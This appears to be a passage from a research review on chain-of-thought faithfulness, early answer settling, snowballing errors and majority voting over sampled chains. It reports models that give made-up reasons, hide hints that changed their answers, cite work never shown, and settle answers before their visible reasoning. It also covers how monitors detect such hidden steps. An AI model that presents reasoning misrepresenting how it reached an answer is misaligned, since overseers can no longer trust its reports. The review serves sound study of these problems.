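Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate of unfaithful reasoning with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens than with a limit of 1,024. With the lower limit, it failed to give a clear answer in at least one attempt on 27.1% of questions, often citing a lack of information. With the higher limit, this fell to 6.5%, but it sometimes made up reasons for a "yes" or "no" instead.

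*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments with altered prompts to find many more unfaithful chains that don't involve planted hints. It also finds chains that give no false reason but leave out an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't predict what the model would do.

### Correct answers with unjustified steps

The examples closest to plausible but wrong proofs come from a second experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, which used problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students. They looked only at solutions with the correct final answer. A language model picked out the steps the written argument depended on and checked each one against eight questions, including whether it was clearly illogical. The researchers then read the solutions it had flagged.

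One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation

$$2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$$

has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, found a solution for $n=1$, although it mixed up two of the numbers when writing it down. For $n=2$, it tried one set of numbers, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. The answer, $n=1$, is correct, but the chain contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step obviously invalid.

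The proof contains an error, and it also refers to completed work that appears nowhere in the text. Either the model guessed and the reference is false, or it did the work internally and the chain leaves out the most important part. A test that checked only the final answer would give this solution full marks.

All three developers' thinking models used fewer such shortcuts than their ordinary models, by about 17 percentage points. The shortcuts also tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with confirmed cases, 65% contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% normally. The researchers treat these rates as lower bounds, partly because each model solved only some of the 215 problems.

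It is less clear whether the models recognised these steps as invalid when they wrote them. Arcuschin and colleagues count a model's later judgement that a step is invalid as a sign of awareness, but an error is easier to find when someone points to a line and asks about it. Unless the chain also makes a false claim, such as one of "careful examination", a shortcut could be a mistake that is accurately shown in the chain.

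### Comparing the tests on the same chains

The tests often disagree about the same chain. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in questions for three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains didn't mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then ran two other tests on these chains.

The first test replaced the chain with three dots. For Llama-3.2-3B with a professor's hint, this changed the answer in about 20–40% of cases, so those chains had influenced the answer even though they didn't mention the hint. For the other models, the answer mostly changed in less than 20% of cases. The second test trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether the answer it gave without reasoning changed. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains the test could be used on had a step that changed the answer when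 forgotten, although one such step was enough for the whole chain to pass.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so leaving something out is not the same as giving a false reason. To test this, they drew 128 chains per question, kept those that gave the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one chain in a set of up to 16 mentioned the hint. For Google's Gemma-3-4B with the professor's hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% for sets of 16.

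That is weak evidence about any particular chain. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains have an 89% chance of including at least one that does. A user normally sees one chain, and wouldn't know which to trust if shown all 16. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, drawing more chains hardly raised the chance of finding a mention. The professor's opinion may be easier to put into words than those hints, or the models may have learnt to mention people's opinions more than formatting.

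One could settle such disagreements by comparing each test with the truth, but nobody has a full record of a model's reasons. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, used human judgement instead. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains from four models on logic, mathematics, factual questions and biology. They judged 23% of the chains with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers:

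| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts could only read the text, and they looked for warning signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations. They classed over half of the unfaithful chains as "spurious", meaning that the steps didn't properly connect to the question or the answer. That is close to judging whether the steps are valid. The experts could therefore mistake an honest report of bad reasoning for an unfaithful one, or accept a fluent argument for an answer the model already had as faithful.

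Shen and colleagues then checked how well 11 methods, including simple baselines, matched the experts' labels. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most of the unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms. On algebra chains from Llama 3.1 8B, inserting mistakes scored 66.7 out of 100, early answering 53.3, and a language model that judged the whole chain 67.8. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 42.6, 10.7 and 54.5. Early answering was barely better there than random guessing, which scored 10.1 on the same chains. The judge models did best overall, but they had the advantage of reading the same text as the experts and looking for similar signs.

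Their lead did not hold up in later tests. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. On the benchmark's factual questions, with a Qwen3 model, early answering scored 72.2% and a judge model 57.1%. On biology, the scores were 50.5% and 44.4%. A classifier that used the model's internal activations did better on average than both.

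Tests of how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought can rank a less faithful model above a more faithful one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measured how much models' answer probabilities shifted when the chain was missing. The shift was smaller for the model that was more faithful by an outside criterion.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose looking at dependence within the chain. They first work out which earlier steps logically support each step. They then measure how much the model's probabilities for that step depend on the supporting steps and how much on everything else in the chain. For a step $A_i$ with supporting steps $\sigma(A_i)$ and a question $q$, the unfaithful part is

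$$I\big(A_i;\ \text{earlier steps outside }\sigma(A_i)\ \big|\ q,\sigma(A_i)\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. If the third line of a calculation claims to follow from the second but the model really relied on the first, this quantity is above zero. The measure had only a weak or inconsistent link with whether the answer was correct. It also has a blind spot, because it counts only the influence of earlier steps. A model that gets its answer straight from the question, or from a hint inside it, would add almost nothing to the score.

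### Problems that need a chain

An incomplete chain can still help people understand what a model is doing, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The hints in Anthropic's tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. If a model needs the chain to work something out, the steps are much more likely to appear there.

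METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so the models were very unlikely to guess them. Each prompt included one of 131 clues, some simple and others complicated. One was an email exchange containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, which has the answer 11, and an instruction to add 4, so the model had to solve the riddle to get 15.

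Among 21,272 chains with clues too complex to use without a chain, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a chain that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 passes even if the model gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, chains often failed even with complex clues. The written steps therefore showed the calculation more reliably than they showed where it came from.

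For many purposes, it may be enough to detect that a model used a clue at all. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the chain but not the clue, and asked it whether the model that wrote the chain had really solved the problem. o3 identified 99.3% of the chains that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. Even when the model could use the clue without a chain, o3 identified about 99% on average.

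Those figures probably overstate how well this would work in practice. The chains with clues came from problems that the model couldn't solve, and the others from problems it had solved at least once. A failed attempt followed by a sudden correct answer is suspicious whether or not the chain describes the clue. Most alarms would also be false if models rarely used clues. If one chain in 1,000 used a clue, only about one alarm in 40 would be real. The models had also ignored most clues until METR wrote a prompt to make them use the clues, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more.

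The result is still strong evidence that models write down the steps they can't do without a chain, but those steps differ between models. In Lanham and colleagues' addition problems, larger models more often reached the same answer without a chain as with one, so a stronger model may be able to do a calculation without showing it, even if a weaker model has to write it out.

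## Answers settled before the reasoning is finished

A chain of thought can be stuck or unfaithful, and either problem can occur without the other. A stuck chain is on a path that probably won't lead to the right answer. An unfaithful chain misrepresents how the model reached its answer, which may well be right. Suppose a model is asked whether 221 is prime. It can discover that 221 is not prime by trying the primes in order up to 13, since 13 × 17 = 221.

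| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model tries 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, finds that 13 divides 221, and answers "not prime" for that reason. | The model recalls from its training that 221 isn't prime, but writes out the same divisions as if it had needed them. |
| Stuck | The model stops at 11, wrongly treats this as enough, and answers "prime". | The model guesses "prime" at the start, then writes that dividing by 13 leaves a remainder of 4, which fits the guess. |

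In the last case, both faults arise because the model settles on an answer early and then writes text that supports that answer instead of testing it. If the early answer is right, this can still make the chain unfaithful, but it doesn't make the answer wrong.

### Defending a wrong first answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions they had written. The questions were of three types: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. They had to produce that first word in a single pass through the network, which is too little computation to test large numbers or trace long routes, so it was often a bad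 guess. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%.

The models justified every wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 isn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and in a new conversation GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. When the researchers checked the other false claims in the same way, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own claims and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. The researchers call this pattern snowballing, and suggest that the models made the false claims to stay consistent with what they had already written. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the check covered only false claims and a model that tends to say "no" would do well on it.

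Adding "Let's think step by step" removed most of the wrong answers, since the models could now reason before answering. The error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. But snowballing also occurred within the chains of thought. In one, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E, when there were only two, and then made up a third to complete the list. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

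Raising the temperature didn't help with the original questions. Zhang and colleagues thought beam search might, because it could keep candidate answers that began with a different word, but they couldn't try it with OpenAI's software. Beam search would have helped only if the failures were search errors.

Reasoning models write a chain before they answer, so they rarely have to commit to an answer with their first word. Their chains still contain false statements about facts that they can get right when asked separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two small Qwen3 models, one of them a reasoning model. A larger model found the false statement in each failed chain and turned it into a separate question. The small model answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of the cases with such errors.

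The surrounding text may have caused these errors, but they may also have been chance. A model that gets a fact right four times out of five will usually pass the separate check even if the context had nothing to do with its mistake. The experiment also didn't test whether the false statements defended an earlier answer.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that errors also cluster in long factual texts. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the smallest Qwen3 model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the largest, with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Some of this clustering could come from parts of a topic that the model learned poorly. *PHRBench* (2026) found that models sometimes detect and correct a false premise but still reach a wrong answer.

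So snowballing probably persists in a weaker form, but none of these three studies shows a leading reasoning model defending an early answer with claims it would otherwise reject.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

In the 2023 experiments, the early answer appeared in the text. A reasoning model may settle on an answer thousands of tokens before it writes one, so researchers need other ways to detect it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three methods in *Reasoning Theater*.

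The first was a probe, a small classifier that learned to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose. Its input was the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token. The researchers trained it on openings of random length from chains whose final answers they knew. Probes that used the activations for only one token did little better than chance. The version that worked learned how much weight to give each token so far, combined their activations, and produced a probability for each option.

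The second method cut the chain short and made the model choose an option at once, as in the early-answering test. In the third, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, it had indicated. If the probe and the forced answer match the final choice long before Gemini can identify it, the model has settled on its answer before the text shows it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

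They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where most questions need only recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA whose questions usually take several steps. The table shows the differences in how fast the three methods' accuracy rose along the chain. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the model worked it out.

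| Model | Questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose values on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions were still about half of its MMLU values.

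One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe started at 90% or more and never fell below that.

On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the model corrected itself. The probe at first favoured an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the options. At step 38, the model noticed that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's reading changed at about the same time.

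Steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or expresses a sudden realisation are some evidence of real reasoning. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark these steps, which made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 confident chains and 4.5% in the others. The researchers conclude that such steps are usually genuine, but the rate in confident chains was still nearly half the rate in the others, which leaves many steps that changed nothing. The steps also did not consistently come just before or just after a shift in the probe's reading.

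Model size mattered too. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain, while in the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 it was high almost immediately. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without a chain. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of this link. So as models improve, they will probably settle more of their answers before writing anything.

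### Where the answer settles on harder problems

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, the 2025 AIME, GPQA-Diamond and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles. To study only problems where the chain made a difference, they removed every case in which the model was right without a chain, and every chain that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

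They then cut each remaining chain after every sentence and made the model answer. If $p_i$ is its confidence in the answer it gives after $i$ sentences, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model's confidence after four successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92. The boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.65. Real chains often had a similar jump. For GPT-OSS on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

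The boundary usually came well before the end of the chain. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of its text, depending on the test, and GPT-OSS after 43–68%. Much of the remaining text was hedging and rechecking.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the type of model matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal. The two results are compatible because Scalena and colleagues removed questions that the models could answer without a chain of thought, and so left out the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning.

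Before the boundary, models' confidence in other answers was sometimes fairly high and then fell. GPT-OSS chains with such temporary answers were more than twice as long as those without. Separate chains for the same problem tended to include the same temporary answers, so some of the wrong ones seem to come from the problem rather than from chance in sampling.

To check whether the text after the boundary mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's AIME chains by up to 5 and had the model answer again. In one version, they cut the chain off at the boundary and altered numbers in the remaining text. In the other, they kept the whole chain and altered numbers only after the boundary.

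| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, altered before the boundary | Same answer, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more, though the comparison exaggerates this somewhat. When the researchers altered the later text, the model still had the intact earlier part, but when they altered the earlier part, nothing was left to correct the changes. The later text still had some influence, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of cases. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless.

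The boundary differs slightly from a decisive step, which changes the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues. Halfway through a long multiplication, a model may be almost certain to finish correctly but still not have reached the boundary, because it couldn't give the product if someone stopped it there.

### How often early answers are wrong

A chain that settles on an answer early is stuck only if that answer is wrong. Scalena and colleagues kept only chains that greatly raised confidence in the correct answer, so their results can't show how often models settle on a wrong one.

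An older study, *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), included wrong answers. It asked Llama 2 models and a related model, Vicuna, for an answer before the chain and after each sentence. The models gave the same answer every time in 43–52% of cases on MMLU and in 12–26% of cases on a harder set of reasoning tasks.

These unchanging answers were more accurate than the others. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, 86% of them were correct, compared with 39% of the answers that changed during the reasoning. Changing the answer did more good than harm overall, so the gap doesn't mean that reconsidering was a mistake. The models reconsidered more on hard questions, which they got wrong more often anyway.

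These figures imply that roughly 20–40% of the wrong MMLU answers, depending on the model, came from chains in which the answer never changed. Holding on to a first answer can therefore explain only a minority of these models' failures. About 20% of the chains with correct answers also contained reasoning errors.

### Does settling early make a chain unfaithful?

The text a model writes after settling on an answer may be a real check that finds nothing wrong, rather than pretence. In the study by Kang and colleagues, such checks nearly always left the answer unchanged but still corrected some of the errors.

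Results from stopping chains early are consistent with models doing some useful checking in the later steps. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. Scalena and colleagues used a probe to stop chains on the logic puzzles once the answer seemed to have settled. This shortened the text by only 6% but lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%, perhaps because the probe sometimes stopped the model too soon.

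A probe may also detect a leaning rather than a decision, because it learns to predict the final answer from anything useful in the activations, including knowledge the model hasn't used yet. Similarly, a student may have a hunch about an exam question and then work it out properly. Someone who knew the hunch could often predict the answer, even though the student's working was genuine.

The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was well calibrated, so when it gave an option a probability of 90%, the model reached a different final answer about one time in ten. The Python question was one of those cases. None of them are among the 215 confident chains, because a chain counted as confident only if the probe's reading stayed at 90% or above to the end. Boppana and colleagues could therefore identify confident chains only after the chains had finished.

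Forcing an answer has a similar weakness. It shows which answer the model would give if it had to stop, but, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, the demand for an answer may push the model to commit when it would otherwise have kept reasoning. Neither team checked whether altering the activations that the probe reads changes the final answer, which would be a better test of whether the early leaning produces that answer.

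A chain of thought can be accurate even if it omits that the answer was already settled. It may go through the options in an order that reflects how the model compares them. It becomes misleading if it presents a settled answer as still open, or gives reasons that didn't affect the answer. "I need to recall the term" is a borderline case, because the model may have needed to retrieve supporting facts even though it could already pick the right option. Early settling is therefore good evidence that a chain is incomplete, but weaker evidence that its contents are wrong.

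Boppana and colleagues suggest that training explains why models don't indicate when they have settled on an answer. Rewards for correct answers encourage relevant and mostly accurate text, but they do little to encourage brevity or this kind of disclosure.

### Errors that disappear without comment

Snowballing keeps a model on a bad path, but a model can also recover from an error without the chain showing how. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions to school word problems, changed a number, and had the same model continue from there.

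In one problem, a farm has 10 acres that each produce 5 tons of grapes, and each ton makes two barrels of wine. The researchers changed the 5 to a 7 in GPT-4's solution. GPT-4 still multiplied 10 by 5 and correctly answered 100 barrels, without mentioning the 7.

Three annotators read the continuations and counted a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or stated the correct value straight afterwards. They counted it as unfaithful if the right answer appeared without any of these. The table shows the results on GSM8K, as percentages of all continuations, when the researchers raised a number by 1 or by 101.

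| Model | Error | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7 | 2.7 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79.3 | 7.0 | 72.3 |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, which is easier to notice. GPT-4 also acknowledged the error more often, while most of the extra recoveries by the other two did not mention it. Yee and colleagues take such differences as evidence that separate mechanisms produce acknowledged and unacknowledged recoveries.

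A model can sometimes correct an error silently by copying the right number from the question, which doesn't require hidden reasoning. Yee and colleagues also use "faithful" to mean that the text is a reasonable argument for the answer, which is closer to validity than to an accurate report of the model's computation. But if the written steps lead to one answer and the model gives another, those steps can't fully explain the model's answer. These models are old, but Mistral Large also corrected an error without mentioning it in more recent tests by Aravindan and Kejriwal.

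The experiment also shows that an error can become harder to recover from when later text seems to confirm it. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered in 95% of cases when the researchers miscopied a number that had already appeared correctly, and in 79% when they altered the result of a new calculation. When they altered both a result and its next appearance in the chain, GPT-4 recovered in only 26%.

When the prompt told Claude 3 Opus to notice and fix any mistakes, its faithful recoveries on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16% of continuations. Its total recoveries rose from 70% to 77%, so most still contained no mention of the error.

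## Sampling many chains and voting on the answer

When a model settles on a wrong answer partway through a chain of thought, it often keeps that answer to the end. If it starts again from the question, it may reason differently and reach another answer. Self-consistency uses this variation by sampling many chains and choosing the most common answer.

### The method

Wang and colleagues proposed this procedure in 2022:

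1. Give the model the question. (They also included a few worked examples.)
2. Have it write $m$ chains independently, at a temperature high enough to make them differ. For PaLM they used 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each chain.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1(a_i=a),$$

where $\mathbf 1(a_i=a)$ is 1 if chain $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

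Dividing an answer's count by $m$ estimates $\sum_r P(r,a\mid q)$, the total probability of all chains that end in that answer. Self-consistency therefore estimates the most probable answer, which is 15 in the earlier tree of five chains.

PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with 40 chains per question. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 went from 60.1% to 78.0%, while the much weaker UL2 only went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues had expected gains because different correct lines of reasoning end in the same answer, whereas incorrect ones tend to end in different answers.

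Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work directly for essays or proofs. It also uses only the last line of each chain, so a chain that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as much as a sound one. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (Revalor, Rehman and Pal, 2026) criticises voting for rewarding such lucky guesses.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. The right answer wins a vote of five if it gets three, four or five of the votes:

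$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5\approx 0.68.$$

If the right answer has a probability of only 0.4, the outcome of the vote depends on how the remaining 0.6 is split among the wrong answers. The table compares six wrong answers at 0.1 each with a single wrong answer at 0.6. Ties are broken at random.

| Right answer | Wrong answers | 1 chain | 5 chains | 25 chains | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
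| 0.6 | one at 0.4 | 60% | 68% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.4 | six at 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.4 | one at 0.6 | 40% | 32% | 15% | 0% |

The right answer can win with well under half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more. With enough chains, the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer. Voting can therefore correct for a chain that goes wrong by chance, but if the most frequent answer is wrong, sampling more chains won't correct the error. Voting hardly helped on Saparov and He's logic proofs.

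### Why pass@k keeps rising when the vote has levelled off

Suppose each chain has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer and a 50% chance of reaching one particular wrong answer. Twenty chains have an 88% chance of including the right answer at least once, and more chains raise that chance, but a vote among the 20 almost never picks it.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, found this pattern on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). They drew 256 chains per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains. The share of problems with at least one correct chain kept rising, while the vote's accuracy levelled off after about 20 chains. The gap consists of problems that the model can solve but usually gets wrong, which voting can't fix, though a verifier might.

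More votes can lower the total score. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* for sets that mix easy and hard questions with two possible answers. If 60% of the questions are easy, and a model gets each easy question right 90% of the time and each hard one 40% of the time, a single chain scores 70% on average. Three votes raise this to 72.4%, but five give 72.2%, 25 give about 66%, and the score approaches 60% as more votes are added. The easy questions gain nearly all they can from the first few votes. Accuracy on the hard questions starts closer to 50%, so it falls slowly and keeps falling long after the easy ones have stopped improving.

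Other mixtures produce a steady rise, a steady fall, or a fall followed by a rise. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions from MMLU, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased.

By the same arithmetic, a single-chain score doesn't show how much voting will help. A model that always gets the same 70% of yes/no questions right gains nothing from voting, while a model with a 65% chance of getting each question right approaches 100% as votes are added. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a real case in which a model with lower single-call accuracy than another overtook it after voting.

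Voting can also hurt on most questions in a set. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the GPQA-Diamond problems for one small model and 65.7% for another, though the second model's accuracy was close to guessing. Those are percentages of problems, so they don't imply a lower total score. If a model is right 30% of the time on six problems and 55% of the time on four, it will average four right answers with one chain per problem. Voting over unlimited chains also gives four, because it gets the six wrong and the four right.

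An ideal rule would use voting only where it helps. Choosing the best number of chains for each problem in hindsight would have added 14–17 points of accuracy over a single chain. Neither of the paper's two practical rules, one based on how much the chains agreed and the other on entropy, came close to that gain. They changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always using 64 chains.

### What voting adds to reasoning models

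Voting has produced large gains for reasoning models on difficult tests, even though these models already try several approaches within one chain. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, generated 4,096 chains per problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them for a vote. The last column of the table shows the results when only the 10% of chains with the highest confidence near their end are kept (a method described below).

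| Model | Test | One chain | Vote of 512 | Vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 62.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 68.9 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

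Ordinary voting added between 3 and 14 points but required a lot of computation. Raising another model, Qwen3-8B, from 68% to 82% on the 2025 AIME took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens.

Voting can add little on tests that a model already nearly always passes. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 chains, using about 15 times the compute. The smaller Flash-Lite got slightly worse beyond 15 chains, which Loo attributes to noise from the extra chains. This dip is weak evidence about voting because the test was small and a second model chose the most consistent answer, whereas in voting a program counts the answers.

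*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tests voting with questions from the American law school admission test. On 77 questions, voting over five answers left GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97.4% and gave Claude Opus 4 two more correct answers. When these models were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and turned no correct answers wrong. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it corrected 98 answers and turned 58 correct ones wrong.

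A strong model's errors may coincide because it reasons, or because of its size or training data. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, separated these explanations by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Each model answered each problem eight times in both modes. If $n$ of the answers are wrong and $n_a$ of those are the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two different wrong samples agree is

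$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if four of the six wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "7", then $C$ is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 0.47.

Turning reasoning on raised the average of this measure in all ten combinations of model and test. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.10 to 0.19 on AIME problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that each model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it doesn't just reflect the harder problems that are left once a model improves. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key might contribute, since a model that reasons well would repeatedly give the same correct answer and have it marked wrong.

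Errors that coincide are harder to outvote, but reasoning also makes errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. These effects roughly cancelled out. Across eight open models, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 whether or not the models reasoned, which raised scores by 1.1 points for those that did and 3.5 points for those that didn't.

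### Weighting votes by confidence

In the earlier PaLM experiment, giving more weight to chains with a higher length-adjusted probability did not improve on counting every chain equally, because the model assigned about the same probability to its chains, including the wrong ones.

Fu and colleagues used a more local measure, the confidence at token $i$:

$$C_i=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j),$$

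where $P_i(1),\dots,P_i(k)$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens. It may look upside down, but when one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. For $k=2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

Averaging confidence over a whole chain can hide a short stretch of faulty reasoning. Fu and colleagues therefore also averaged it over windows of up to 2,048 tokens, and scored each chain by its least confident windows or by its final 2,048 tokens. They then discarded the lowest-scoring chains and let the others vote in proportion to their scores.

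Keeping the top 10% of chains raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the 2025 AIME from 97.0% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one problem, since the AIME has only 30 problems a year. DeepSeek-8B's 14-point gain on HMMT is more impressive, but the same setting lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score there by 4 points. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a few chains is risky if a model is confidently wrong. They also offer a safer setting that drops only the bottom 10%, though it usually changes little.

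Weighting votes without discarding any chains seems to have almost no effect. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes of eight chains, on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time and was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found only marginal changes to the majority answer with 128 chains, except when filtering removed 90% of them.

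High confidence in the final answer can even be a sign of error. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer's tokens was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off, but of an error with reasoning on. Althoubi's explanation is that the answer may have been fixed long before the chain states it, so the probability at the end reflects how firmly it was fixed. This fits the earlier evidence that many chains settle on an answer early.

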